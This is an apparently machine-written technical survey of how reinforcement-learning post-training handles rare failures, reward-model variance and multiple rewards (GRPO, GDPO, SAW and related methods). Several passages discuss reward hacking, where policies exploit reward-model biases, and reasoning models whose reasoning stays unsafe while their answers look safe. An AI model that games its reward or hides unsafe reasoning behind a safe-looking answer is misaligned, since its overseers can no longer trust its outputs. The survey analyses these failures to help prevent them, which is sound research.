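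Rare failures can't be the whole explanation, because they don't always help. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on problems they knew it sometimes failed, sampling 16 answers to each problem at a time. At the pass rates they measured, between 12% and 59% of these groups would have contained a failure, but the model's average score rose only from 40.6 to 40.7. They used Dr. GRPO, which gives rare failures less weight. Their model had also already learned to reason at length, whereas Yang and colleagues ran Qwen3 with its long reasoning mode off. Liang and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 21.5% on AIME 2025 with that mode off and 42.1% with it on, so a little training may have been enough to bring out ability the model already had.

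### Restarting from a rare mistake

Kim and colleagues argue that a nearly solved problem still has informative failures, but ordinary sampling rarely produces them. They sampled 128 answers to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The model answered 2,455 of the problems correctly every time. It failed another 2,147 between one and seven times, and most of these would have shown no failures in a sample of eight answers.

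Their method, failure-prefix conditioning, takes one wrong solution to each of those 2,147 problems and cuts it off at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length. The model writes 32 continuations from each cut, and a program checks their final answers. The model usually recovers less often from longer wrong openings. For each problem, the researchers keep the opening that gives a success rate closest to 50%, and train on the problem plus that opening as a new prompt. The reward still depends only on the final answer.

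Under Dr. GRPO, a prompt with a 50% pass rate has about nine times the expected weight of one with a 97% pass rate. Training from the failed openings raised the average over five maths benchmarks to 44.5, compared with 40.7 for the same problems without those openings and 40.9 for the full MATH set. Training on 2,147 new problems that the model solved about half the time gave 44.0, or 44.4 with a longer limit on answers, so the recycled problems were about as useful as new ones of ideal difficulty.

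The target difficulty made little difference. Aiming for a 25% or 75% pass rate gave averages of 44.2 and 43.9, and cutting every wrong solution in half gave 44.3. Once progress had stopped, collecting fresh mistakes from the improved model raised the average to 45.0, while further training on the old ones did not improve it. Adding problems that the model failed more often lowered the average to 42.3, which the researchers can't fully explain. By contrast, when Yang and colleagues mixed solved and unsolved problems, their deliberately wrong answers improved the average at every ratio they tried.

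After training, the model's accuracy also depended less on how its solution began. Continuing from the first 30% of a wrong solution lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. Continuing from the first 30% of a correct solution raised its accuracy by only 12.1 points, compared with 20.0. Kim and colleagues list this weaker use of correct reasoning among their method's limits. They also tested only maths and only one small model, for which harder problems were still easy to find. Finding the failures took 3.3 billion tokens of generated text and choosing the cuts took another 1.9 billion, though more efficient sampling reduces the total to about 0.75 billion.

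Failure-prefix conditioning also can't use the 2,455 problems that the model never failed. Deliberately wrong answers make those problems usable, but they may contain mistakes that the model would never make unprompted.

### Beyond maths

Both methods depend on an exact checker. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of good answers, and a developer samples 128 answers per prompt from a model that never breaks the rule. On 72% of prompts, the judge will fail at least one answer, and the developer will collect that good answer as a rare mistake. Testing the cuts gives some protection, because the opening of a good answer won't make later failures more common, but cutting every failure in half skips that test.

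A wrong answer in maths is harmless. To create the same contrast between passing and failing answers for a rule against helping with weapons, the developer needs a model to write the dangerous text, which a well-trained model should refuse to do. For an agent with access to real tools, the failure may be an action that nobody can undo. Developers can instead rewrite a criterion so that some ordinary answers score higher than others again, or search existing conversations for violations to label.

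The closest safety counterpart is RECAP, introduced in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen et al., 2025). It starts the model's reasoning on a harmful request with an unsafe opening taken from another model, and rewards the final response if it is safe. Learning to avoid wrong answers in maths has no obvious downside, but a model that learns to abandon every permissive line of thought will refuse harmless requests. RECAP therefore also starts the model's reasoning on harmless requests with needlessly cautious openings. Compared with ordinary DAPO training, it raised average safety scores by 12.3% on openly harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, which disguise the harm, and improved helpfulness on harmless requests by 7.8%. But before this training, the two models tested gave safe responses to only 58% and 68% of the prompts in one harmful-request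 benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show whether RECAP helps with a rule that a model almost never breaks.

RECAP rewards only the final response. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) argue that this does little to reduce unsafe reasoning. They gave unsafe openings to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that had not had RECAP training. Its answers were safe 88% of the time, but its reasoning was safe only 53% of the time. They therefore reward the reasoning as well, using a language model as the judge. That judge agreed with human raters 95% of the time, so on rare failures it would have the same weakness as a noisy maths checker.

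## A reward model that ranks well and teaches slowly

A program can check a number, but it can't check whether an explanation is clear or a condolence letter is tactful. For qualities like these, developers train a *reward model*, usually a language model fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. The standard fitting method, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores r₁ and r₂ of two responses to the chance that a person prefers the first:

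P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Because these scores are continuous, the responses in a group rarely all get exactly the same score. But the training signal can still weaken when the responses the policy is likely to give all score nearly the same.

### Why similar scores give a small gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved an upper limit on the gradient for a single prompt:

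‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 L γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

V is the policy's average reward on the prompt, L is the response length, and γ measures how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. As with silent groups, it makes no difference whether the similar responses are all mediocre or all excellent.

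The cause is the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number per complete response y, and the gradient for that number is

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the probability of the response. When the standard deviation is small, likely responses contribute little because their rewards are close to the average, and responses with unusual rewards contribute little because the policy almost never gives them. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses, doesn't have this problem. The gradient for the response to be imitated is 1 − π(y), which is close to 1 when the response is rare.

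The actual gradient can be far below the limit. For pass-or-fail rewards, the update without GRPO's division by σ is proportional to σ², which shrinks much faster than σ^(2/3) as σ approaches zero.

The Adam optimiser doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch at once. If only some prompts have a small standard deviation, their contributions to the gradient remain negligible beside those of the others. The researchers used Adam in their experiments and still found the effect.

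They tested seven text-generation tasks, and in three of them many prompts had a low average reward with almost no spread. In NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage, the initial spread in a prompt's reward correlated at 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed that reward, compared with 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. To rule out the possibility that reinforcement learning failed on these prompts only because it never sampled a good answer, the researchers built small classification tasks in which they could compute the exact gradient over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on inputs with little spread, while supervised fine-tuning soon reached the maximum reward.

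On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.10. None of nine settings with a higher learning rate, a higher temperature or a bonus for varied output exceeded 0.08. A round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand raised the reward to 0.54 and greatly reduced the number of prompts with little spread in reward. A shorter round, with 40% of the steps and 1% of the labelled examples, still led to 96% of the final reward that the full round gave.

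### Order and distance

Those experiments used small models and no reward learned from human feedback. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied learned reward models. Public benchmarks rank these models mostly by *accuracy*, the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward. Reward variance instead depends on how far apart the scores are. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled independently from the policy. A reward model that scores three answers 1, 5 and 9 has the same accuracy as one that scores them 4.9, 5 and 5.1, but if the answers are equally likely, the first model's variance is 1,600 times as large.

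The main theorem gives a minimum time for training to raise the average reward by a chosen amount:

time ≥ C × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

C depends on the chosen amount, the response length, the network and the KL penalty. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of ten. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's own score. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are also small, so a small gradient can't grow quickly once training starts. The theorem gives only a minimum, so it can't predict how long a particular run will take.

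Two further proofs assume exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. The first compares two reward models. One ranks every response correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the likely ones, so training can take arbitrarily long. The other scores one good response far above the rest and ranks all the remaining pairs wrongly. With 100 possible responses, it ranks at most 2% of pairs correctly, yet the policy moves to the good response in a time that depends mainly on how likely that response was initially. Razin and colleagues stress that this doesn't make accurate reward models bad for training. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly.

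The second proof uses two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that already gives the first response fairly often learns quickly from the first reward model but can take arbitrarily long to learn from the second. The opposite is true for a policy that tends to give the second response. Both policies can start with the same average true reward, so the difference doesn't come from one policy being better.

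The size of the gaps between scores matters much less if developers use the reward model only to pick the best of several finished responses. A reward model that ranks responses perfectly is then always optimal, however close its scores are.

The team used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. They then put all the scores on a common scale and used each reward model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The table shows three of the five mixtures.

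| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, one of them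 designed to be accurate but have low reward variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy is not a general rule.

A second experiment used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train policies with up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the scores it gave rose the most during training, but the true reward did not rise more than with the others. Variance mainly affected how fast the reward model's scores rose, and accuracy affected how much of that rise reflected a rise in the true reward.

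Even refined measures of a reward model's accuracy only weakly predict the outcome of training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore ranking errors among responses that score below the policy's average, since training moves the policy away from those anyway. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than the original did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

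### The same reward model after the policy improves

The limit on the gradient applies at every point in training, so the proof about two policies also applies, in effect, to one policy at two points in training. A reward model can therefore become less useful without changing. Early on, some answers are rude or wrong and others are good, so their scores are far apart. Later, the policy rarely gives the bad answers. The reward model would still score them low, but they are now too unlikely to affect the variance much.

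This can happen well before the policy performs well. In a simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best response a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and made the mediocre response more likely than the best one at the start. The policy first put nearly all its probability on the mediocre response and stalled there, because responses with other rewards had become rare. When they cut the mediocre response's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. They call this a beneficial error because the less accurate reward led to faster progress.

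Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 raises the variance but adds no information. It also amplifies the noise in the sampled gradient, and in preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues it didn't change the pattern of results. GRPO cancels the scaling when it divides by σ. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) instead adjusts the individual rewards before GRPO computes the advantages, and proves that this increases the variance. Faster training is then an improvement only if the differences between the scores reflect real differences in quality.

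### What the remaining differences measure

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which hides the fading signal by scaling near-ties up to full-sized advantages. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, that end up with the same advantages. If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.03, they account for about 0.5% of the variance in the first group and 54% in the second. The paper's method therefore subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number instead of dividing by the standard deviation.

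Random errors tend to cancel over many groups, but a reward model's errors are often systematic. For example, it may give slightly higher scores to lists, longer answers or a confident tone, whatever the content. This bias has little effect on which answer scores highest while the answers still differ in quality. Once they are equally good, the bias can determine their ranking in group after group, always in the same direction, and the policy learns to produce the favored features. This is one way *reward hacking* starts, where a policy scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

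*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in image generation. Reward models gave very similar scores to images made from the same prompt, and GRPO enlarged the differences. Training on one reward model led to oversaturated colours and training on another to unnaturally dark pictures, while the reward scores kept rising. After training on the first, the image model's score on a test of how well images match their prompts fell from 61.3 to 58.8. Three learned measures of image quality not used in training rose slightly, so they did not reveal the problem.

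The researchers replaced the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons within each group, and the test score rose to 69.5. Win rates spread the rewards out, but forcing a choice between two equally good images also spreads their rewards, even though neither image is better. The method also used a different judge from the runs it was compared with, so the improvement may come partly from better judgements.

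For language models, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a late decline with judges that reason before giving a verdict. A policy trained with a specially trained judge peaked at a reference rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge. When the judges gave only a verdict, the policy trained with the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout.

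Reward hacking isn't inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward, and checked that reward against an answer key for all 25,600 responses in each training run. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap didn't grow. The policy had only 1.7 billion parameters and the runs were short, so this is weak evidence about long training. Some groups also gave almost no usable signal, which is better than a strong signal in the wrong direction.

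*STAR-GRPO* (2026) makes smaller updates when the scores are less reliable. It assesses each rollout in two ways, estimates reliability from the two assessments, and shrinks the advantages when the group's scores have little support. In two tests where ordinary training led to reward hacking, this limited the influence of the unreliable scores.

### Errors among the best answers

The errors that matter most are probably those among the highest-scoring responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the known solution for training with a KL penalty of strength β:

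π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀ is the policy before training. The exponential gives most of the weight to high-scoring responses. If the true rewards of π₀'s responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives the trained policy's win rate, which is how often its response beats one from π₀.

At β = 0.1, two faulty reward models with the same accuracy and variance can give very different win rates. If one reverses the order of the best half of the responses and the other reverses the worst half, both rank 75% of pairs correctly and move the policy equally far from where it started. A perfect reward model would give a win rate of 90.0%. Reversing the worst half lowers it to 89.8%, while reversing the best half lowers it to 59.5%.

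As a policy improves, more of its responses are ones where such errors matter, and these responses are also the hardest to rank. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics and measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's direct judgement of which response was better. Agreement was 66.2% for pairs from a weak base model and 40.3% for pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Ties counted as wrong, and two good responses can easily pass the same criteria, so the 40.3% doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than chance.

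The researchers then showed GPT-4.1 pairs of very good responses and asked for criteria that would separate them. After four rounds, agreement on the stronger model's pairs rose to 49.2%, or 47.9% when the responses came from a more varied set of models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each version of the rubrics. On medical prompts, its win rate against Qwen3-8B was 21.7% with the original rubrics, 31.4% with the refined ones and 34.4% with those refined on the more varied responses. The last version produced the highest win rate despite its slightly lower agreement, so ranking the top responses well can't fully explain the gains.

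In longer runs, performance with the original rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly, while with the refined rubrics it didn't fall until late in training. The researchers used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that both would reflect the same preferences. But the score on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

### Flattening scores that are already good

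If developers can't make the top scores more reliable, they can reduce the influence of those scores on training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a reference response for each prompt that is good enough, and replace the raw score r with

u = log P(response beats the reference) = log [1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))]

A small rise in r then raises u by 1 − P times as much, where P is the probability that the response beats the reference. The rise in u is 99% of the rise in r when P is 1%, but only 1% of it when P is 99%.

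Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on raw scores would multiply the second response's probability relative to the first by about ten. Training on the transformed scores would multiply it by 1.01. A person would barely notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

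The researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". At every distance from the starting model, training on the transformed scores gave higher win rates according to two separate judges. It also produced fewer very low and very high scores. The policy relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models favoured.

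The reference has to suit the prompt. When the researchers used one fixed reference for every prompt, results were worse than with raw scores, because a reference that is too low flattens the scores while the responses still need work. A reference that is too high has no effect.

The transform also changes the result of adding rewards together. Suppose one response beats the references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another beats them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their summed raw scores are almost equal, because the second response's excellent harmlessness makes up for its poor helpfulness. The sum of the transformed scores favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

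This shape is attractive for a norm that a policy almost always follows. Small differences between acceptable responses have little effect, so the policy has less to exploit, but a response far below the reference still gets almost the full penalty if the reward model recognises the violation. However, when every response in a group is well above the reference, the transformed scores differ only slightly, and GRPO enlarges those differences again when it divides by σ. Keeping the flattening in such groups requires an algorithm without that division, such as Dr. GRPO.

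## Tool calls scored on format and correctness

When training combines several rewards, one may be nearly saturated while the policy is still learning others. How much the nearly saturated reward still affects training depends on how the trainer combines them, and researchers disagree about how much it should. Much of the disagreement concerns tool calling, where a model writes structured instructions to outside software, such as a calendar or a weather service.

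In the NVIDIA paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained small models on this task with two rewards. A program computes both. The format reward is 1 if the response puts its reasoning, tool calls and final answer inside the right tags in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and measures how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values match a reference call.

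### Different results with the same total

GRPO adds up each response's rewards and then normalizes the totals across the group. Suppose both rewards are pass or fail and the group has two responses. If their totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are still −1 and +1, so a response that wins on both criteria gets the same push as one that wins on a single criterion. Liu and colleagues call this reward collapse. (Their formula for the standard deviation differs slightly and gives ±0.71.)

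The GDPO method normalizes each reward separately across the group, adds the results, and then rescales the advantages of the whole batch to a standard size. Before the rescaling, the response that wins on both criteria gets an advantage of +2, and the one that wins on a single criterion gets +1.

Larger groups also contain ties between responses that fail in different ways:

| Responses | Format | Correct call | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO, before rescaling |
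|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| Two | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |

GDPO penalises the correct call in the wrong format more than the wrong call in the right format, regardless of which failure the developers consider worse. Three of the four responses passed on format and only two on correctness, so the format failure is rarer and gets the larger penalty.

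GDPO can't break every tie. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses with format verdicts of 1, 1, 0 and correctness verdicts of 0, 0, 1. Each response totals 1, so GRPO gives no training signal. GDPO normalizes each reward separately and gets non-zero values, but the values for the two rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights. Breaking this kind of tie requires unequal weights, graded scores or a third criterion.

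### What separate normalization gained

Liu and colleagues trained each model five times with each method and tested it on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls:

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without dividing by σ | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
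| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GRPO accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained models, and GDPO adds one to three points of accuracy. In *RVPO*, a 2026 paper from Apple, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra repeated the comparison on some of the benchmark's tasks. GDPO led by 1.5 points on the smaller model and by 0.4 on the larger one, where results typically vary by 0.4 points between runs.

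The format score without the division was probably 0% because correctness can vary by six points and format by only one. A group whose responses differ only in format therefore gives small advantages unless they are scaled up.

A second experiment continued training after one reward had saturated. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward was almost perfect within about 100 steps. After about 400 steps of GRPO, correctness began to fall and the longest response in each batch grew sharply, although the average length reward stayed nearly perfect. With GDPO, the longest responses kept getting shorter. On AIME problems, the model scored 29.8% before this training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO, so GDPO shortened the responses with almost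 no loss of accuracy.

### Small fluctuations at full size

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) objects that GDPO gives too much influence to rewards the policy has already learned. In the paper's own tool-calling run, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while format had barely begun to improve. The paper argues that the small differences left in a levelled-off reward are mostly noise, and that this noise interferes with the reward still being learned.

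They illustrate the problem with two groups of four responses, scored between 0 and 1. In the first, GRPO adds a saturated reward to one that the policy is just beginning to earn:

| Response | Saturated reward, relative to its mean | New reward | Total, relative to its mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.03 | 0 | +0.02 | +1.63 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.82 |

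Only response 1 made progress on the new reward, but its advantage is zero. Response 2 ranks first because of a fluctuation in the saturated reward.

In the second group, response 1 does well enough on the new reward for GRPO to rank it first. GDPO reverses the order:

| Response | Saturated reward, normalized | New reward, normalized | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.41 | +1.73 | +0.32 |
| 2 | +1.41 | −0.58 | +0.84 |
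| 3 and 4 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The saturated reward varied by only 0.05 on either side of its mean. Dividing by its standard deviation made that variation almost as large as a real success on the new reward.

Their remedy, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), weights each reward by its *coefficient of variation*, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean, both computed over the whole batch. Each reward's weight is its coefficient divided by the sum of all the rewards' coefficients. If the four responses in the first example made up the whole batch, the coefficients would be about 0.02 and 1.73. The saturated reward would get roughly 1% of the weight, and response 1 would rank first. SAW can apply the weights to the raw rewards in GRPO or to the normalized ones in GDPO, and it adds less than 3% to training time.

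The gains in overall accuracy on a newer version of the benchmark were small:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| 3 billion parameters | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |

Each figure averages four evaluation runs, so it doesn't show how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training. If training runs vary as much here as in Montero and colleagues' experiments, gains of 0.08 and 0.20 are indistinguishable from chance, and gains of about one point are suggestive. On the larger model, GDPO alone scored below GRPO, the opposite of NVIDIA's result.

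### Whether the remaining variation is noise

SAW's premise is doubtful even for its own tool-calling experiment. A program computes both rewards, so a response that scores slightly below the others on correctness contains a mistake, perhaps one wrong parameter value.

The premise is more plausible when a language model is the judge, because its scores can contain checker noise. The error bound that Wang and colleagues proved in *RAGEN-2* is based on this noise.

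He and colleagues also say that a saturated reward keeps a fixed share of the advantage under GDPO. This is true of graded scores that always differ a little, but a pass-or-fail reward still contributes nothing under GDPO when every response in a group passes, as the formula in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows.

For a pass-or-fail rule with pass rate p, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so the coefficient of variation is

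√(p(1−p)) / p = √((1−p)/p)

Beside a criterion that the policy passes half the time, the rule would get these weights:

| Pass rate of the rule | Coefficient of variation | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.95 | 91% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 25% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 3% |

SAW therefore treats rare passes as valuable information and rare failures as noise, although a checker can be wrong about either. It also adds to the discount that a saturated rule already gets under GDPO. With groups of eight, a rule with a 99% pass rate has one-eighteenth of the expected weight, the same as an almost-solved maths problem, and SAW cuts that by another factor of ten, to about 1/180.

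The effect on a single violation can be a change of sign. Suppose that, across the batch, the policy keeps a safety rule 99% of the time and completes its task 50% of the time. In one group of eight, four responses complete the task, and one of those four breaks the rule to do so. The advantages, before any rescaling across the batch, are:

| Method | Completes the task, breaks the rule (1) | Completes the task, keeps the rule (3) | Fails the task, keeps the rule (4) |
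|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| GRPO with SAW | +0.84 | +1.05 | −1.00 |
| GDPO | −1.65 | +1.38 | −0.62 |
| GDPO with SAW | +1.33 | +1.89 | −1.75 |

GRPO treats the violation the same as a harmless failure, which is another case of reward collapse. GDPO penalises it more than twice as much as a harmless failure. With SAW added to either method, training reinforces the violation.

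SAW would restore the rule's weight once the policy had also mastered the task, since two criteria with the same pass rate get equal weight. Until then, the policy would learn the task with little pressure to keep following the rule. He and colleagues didn't test a safety rule, so these figures follow from their formula, and no experiment has yet confirmed them.

### Evidence from other ways of weighting

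In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce the weight of saturated rewards more directly. They multiply each normalized reward by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the batch average as a fraction of the possible range and γ sets how strong the discount is. They also derive the value of γ at which a response's advantage changes sign, which is about 0.25 for the violation in the table. Their main comparison of methods used γ = 0.75.

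In 15 comparisons with GDPO on maths benchmarks, their method was more accurate in 12 but broke the length limit, a rule the models already mostly satisfied, more often in 10. The share of over-long responses never exceeded 1.7%, which hardly matters for a length limit. But in one comparison it rose from 0.2% to 0.7%, and a developer would take the same proportional rise in safety violations seriously. Each figure comes from one training run. The researchers note that nothing in the method requires the policy to preserve what it has already mastered.

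They also compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using two or three seeds for each trained version:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues' method | 49.9% | 856 |

SAW beat GDPO by almost five points, a much larger margin than in the tool-calling experiment. But a program measured both correctness and length, so SAW had no checker noise to remove. It probably gained by shifting weight from length to correctness, which is consistent with the longer responses. Down-weighting a saturated reward can make sense even if the remaining variation is real, provided the developers can accept some decline on that criterion.

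Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, use the standard deviation within each group as the weight. Since GDPO divides each reward by that same standard deviation, the two steps cancel, leaving

A_i = Σ_k w_k (r_ik − mean(r_k)) / Σ_k w_k σ_k

Here r_ik is response i's score on reward k, w_k is that reward's weight, and σ_k is its standard deviation in the group. The numerator is the same as in GRPO with summed rewards, so responses with equal totals still get equal advantages. The violation and the harmless failures in the example would each get −0.45. DVAO differs from GRPO only in making the advantages smaller when the rewards rank the responses differently.

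DVAO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's tool-call accuracy to 56.7% and its format compliance to 76.7%. GDPO reached 52.7% and 65.9%, and GRPO on summed rewards reached 51.0% and 60.5%. DVAO can't distinguish between responses with the same total reward, so its lead must come from the sizes of the updates. This weakens the case that reward collapse is the main obstacle in tool calling. In the same paper's maths experiments, GDPO kept 97.8% of a 4-billion-parameter model's responses within the length limit but cut its accuracy from 25.8% to 13.4%. NVIDIA's experiments showed no such drop in accuracy, so GDPO's results seem to depend heavily on the setup.

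Montero and colleagues take the opposite approach to SAW and give more weight to whichever reward a response does worst on. They replace GDPO's average of the normalized rewards Z_k with a soft minimum:

A = −(1/c) × ln(average of e^(−c·Z_k))

As c grows, this moves from the average towards the lowest value. With c = 1, the violation in the example gets −1.98, compared with −0.82 from averaging. On tool calls, the model learned the format faster with this method than with GDPO and reached about the same accuracy.

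Putting extra weight on a response's worst score also increases the influence of a bad judge. When the researchers randomly flipped half of a judge's verdicts on one criterion, that criterion's influence rose to 1.19 times an equal share, though test scores didn't detectably fall. When only the worst score counted, its influence rose to 2.10 times an equal share.

None of these formulas distinguishes a real failure from a judge's mistake, but developers can learn more by scoring the same responses again. If a failure disappears on the second scoring, the judge is unreliable on that response. A failure that persists is either real or an error the judge makes consistently, and someone has to read the response to find out which.

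### When only one criterion varies

As in the paracetamol example, GRPO cancels the weight of a criterion that is the only one to vary within a group. This protects a safety rule that has a tiny weight. Suppose all eight responses complete the task and one breaks the rule. With weight w on the rule and pass rate p in the group, the advantage of the violation is

w(0 − p) / (w√(p(1−p))) = −√(p/(1−p))

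When seven of eight responses follow the rule, the one that breaks it gets an advantage of −2.65, whether the rule carries 50% or 3% of the total weight. The same is true when all eight responses fail the task, and under DVAO.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* tested this cancellation by varying the coefficient on its agents' extra reward for predictions. Early in training, many groups contained only failed attempts, so the extra reward supplied most of the variation. Raising its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 didn't increase the largest advantages, which stayed between about 7 and 9. The agents' success rate fell to 1% or less at all three coefficients tested. The cancellation that preserves the training signal from a rarely broken rule can therefore also let a trivial reward strongly affect training, even when developers meant to keep its effect small.

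The protection is lost if the trainer applies the weight after normalizing. GDPO with SAW would give the lone violation −0.48, because it multiplies −2.65 by the rule's small weight. Omitting the division, as Dr. GRPO does, also lets the weight take effect. Montero and colleagues point out that the weight cancels out if developers apply it to a pass-or-fail reward before GDPO normalizes that reward.

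How often a violation keeps its full advantage depends on whether scores on the other criteria vary within a group. If the policy has a 50% chance of completing each task, fewer than 1% of groups of eight have the same task result throughout. If it always completes half the tasks and never completes the others, every group has the same task result throughout, and each violation keeps its full advantage.

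Weights are therefore an unreliable way to set priorities. Liu and colleagues found that halving the weight of their length reward barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, under either GRPO or GDPO. They had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct responses. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of over-long responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a similar condition after four failed attempts to train with variants of GDPO. It attributes the failure of the first run, which used five rewards, to the extra rewards diluting the correctness signal.

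For a safety rule, the condition should be reversed, so that a response earns the task reward only if it follows the rule. The violating response in the group of eight would then score zero on both criteria. GRPO would give it an advantage of −1.89, versus −0.38 for a harmless failure, and even with SAW's weights it would get −0.94 instead of +0.84.

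## Rubrics for medical and visual answers

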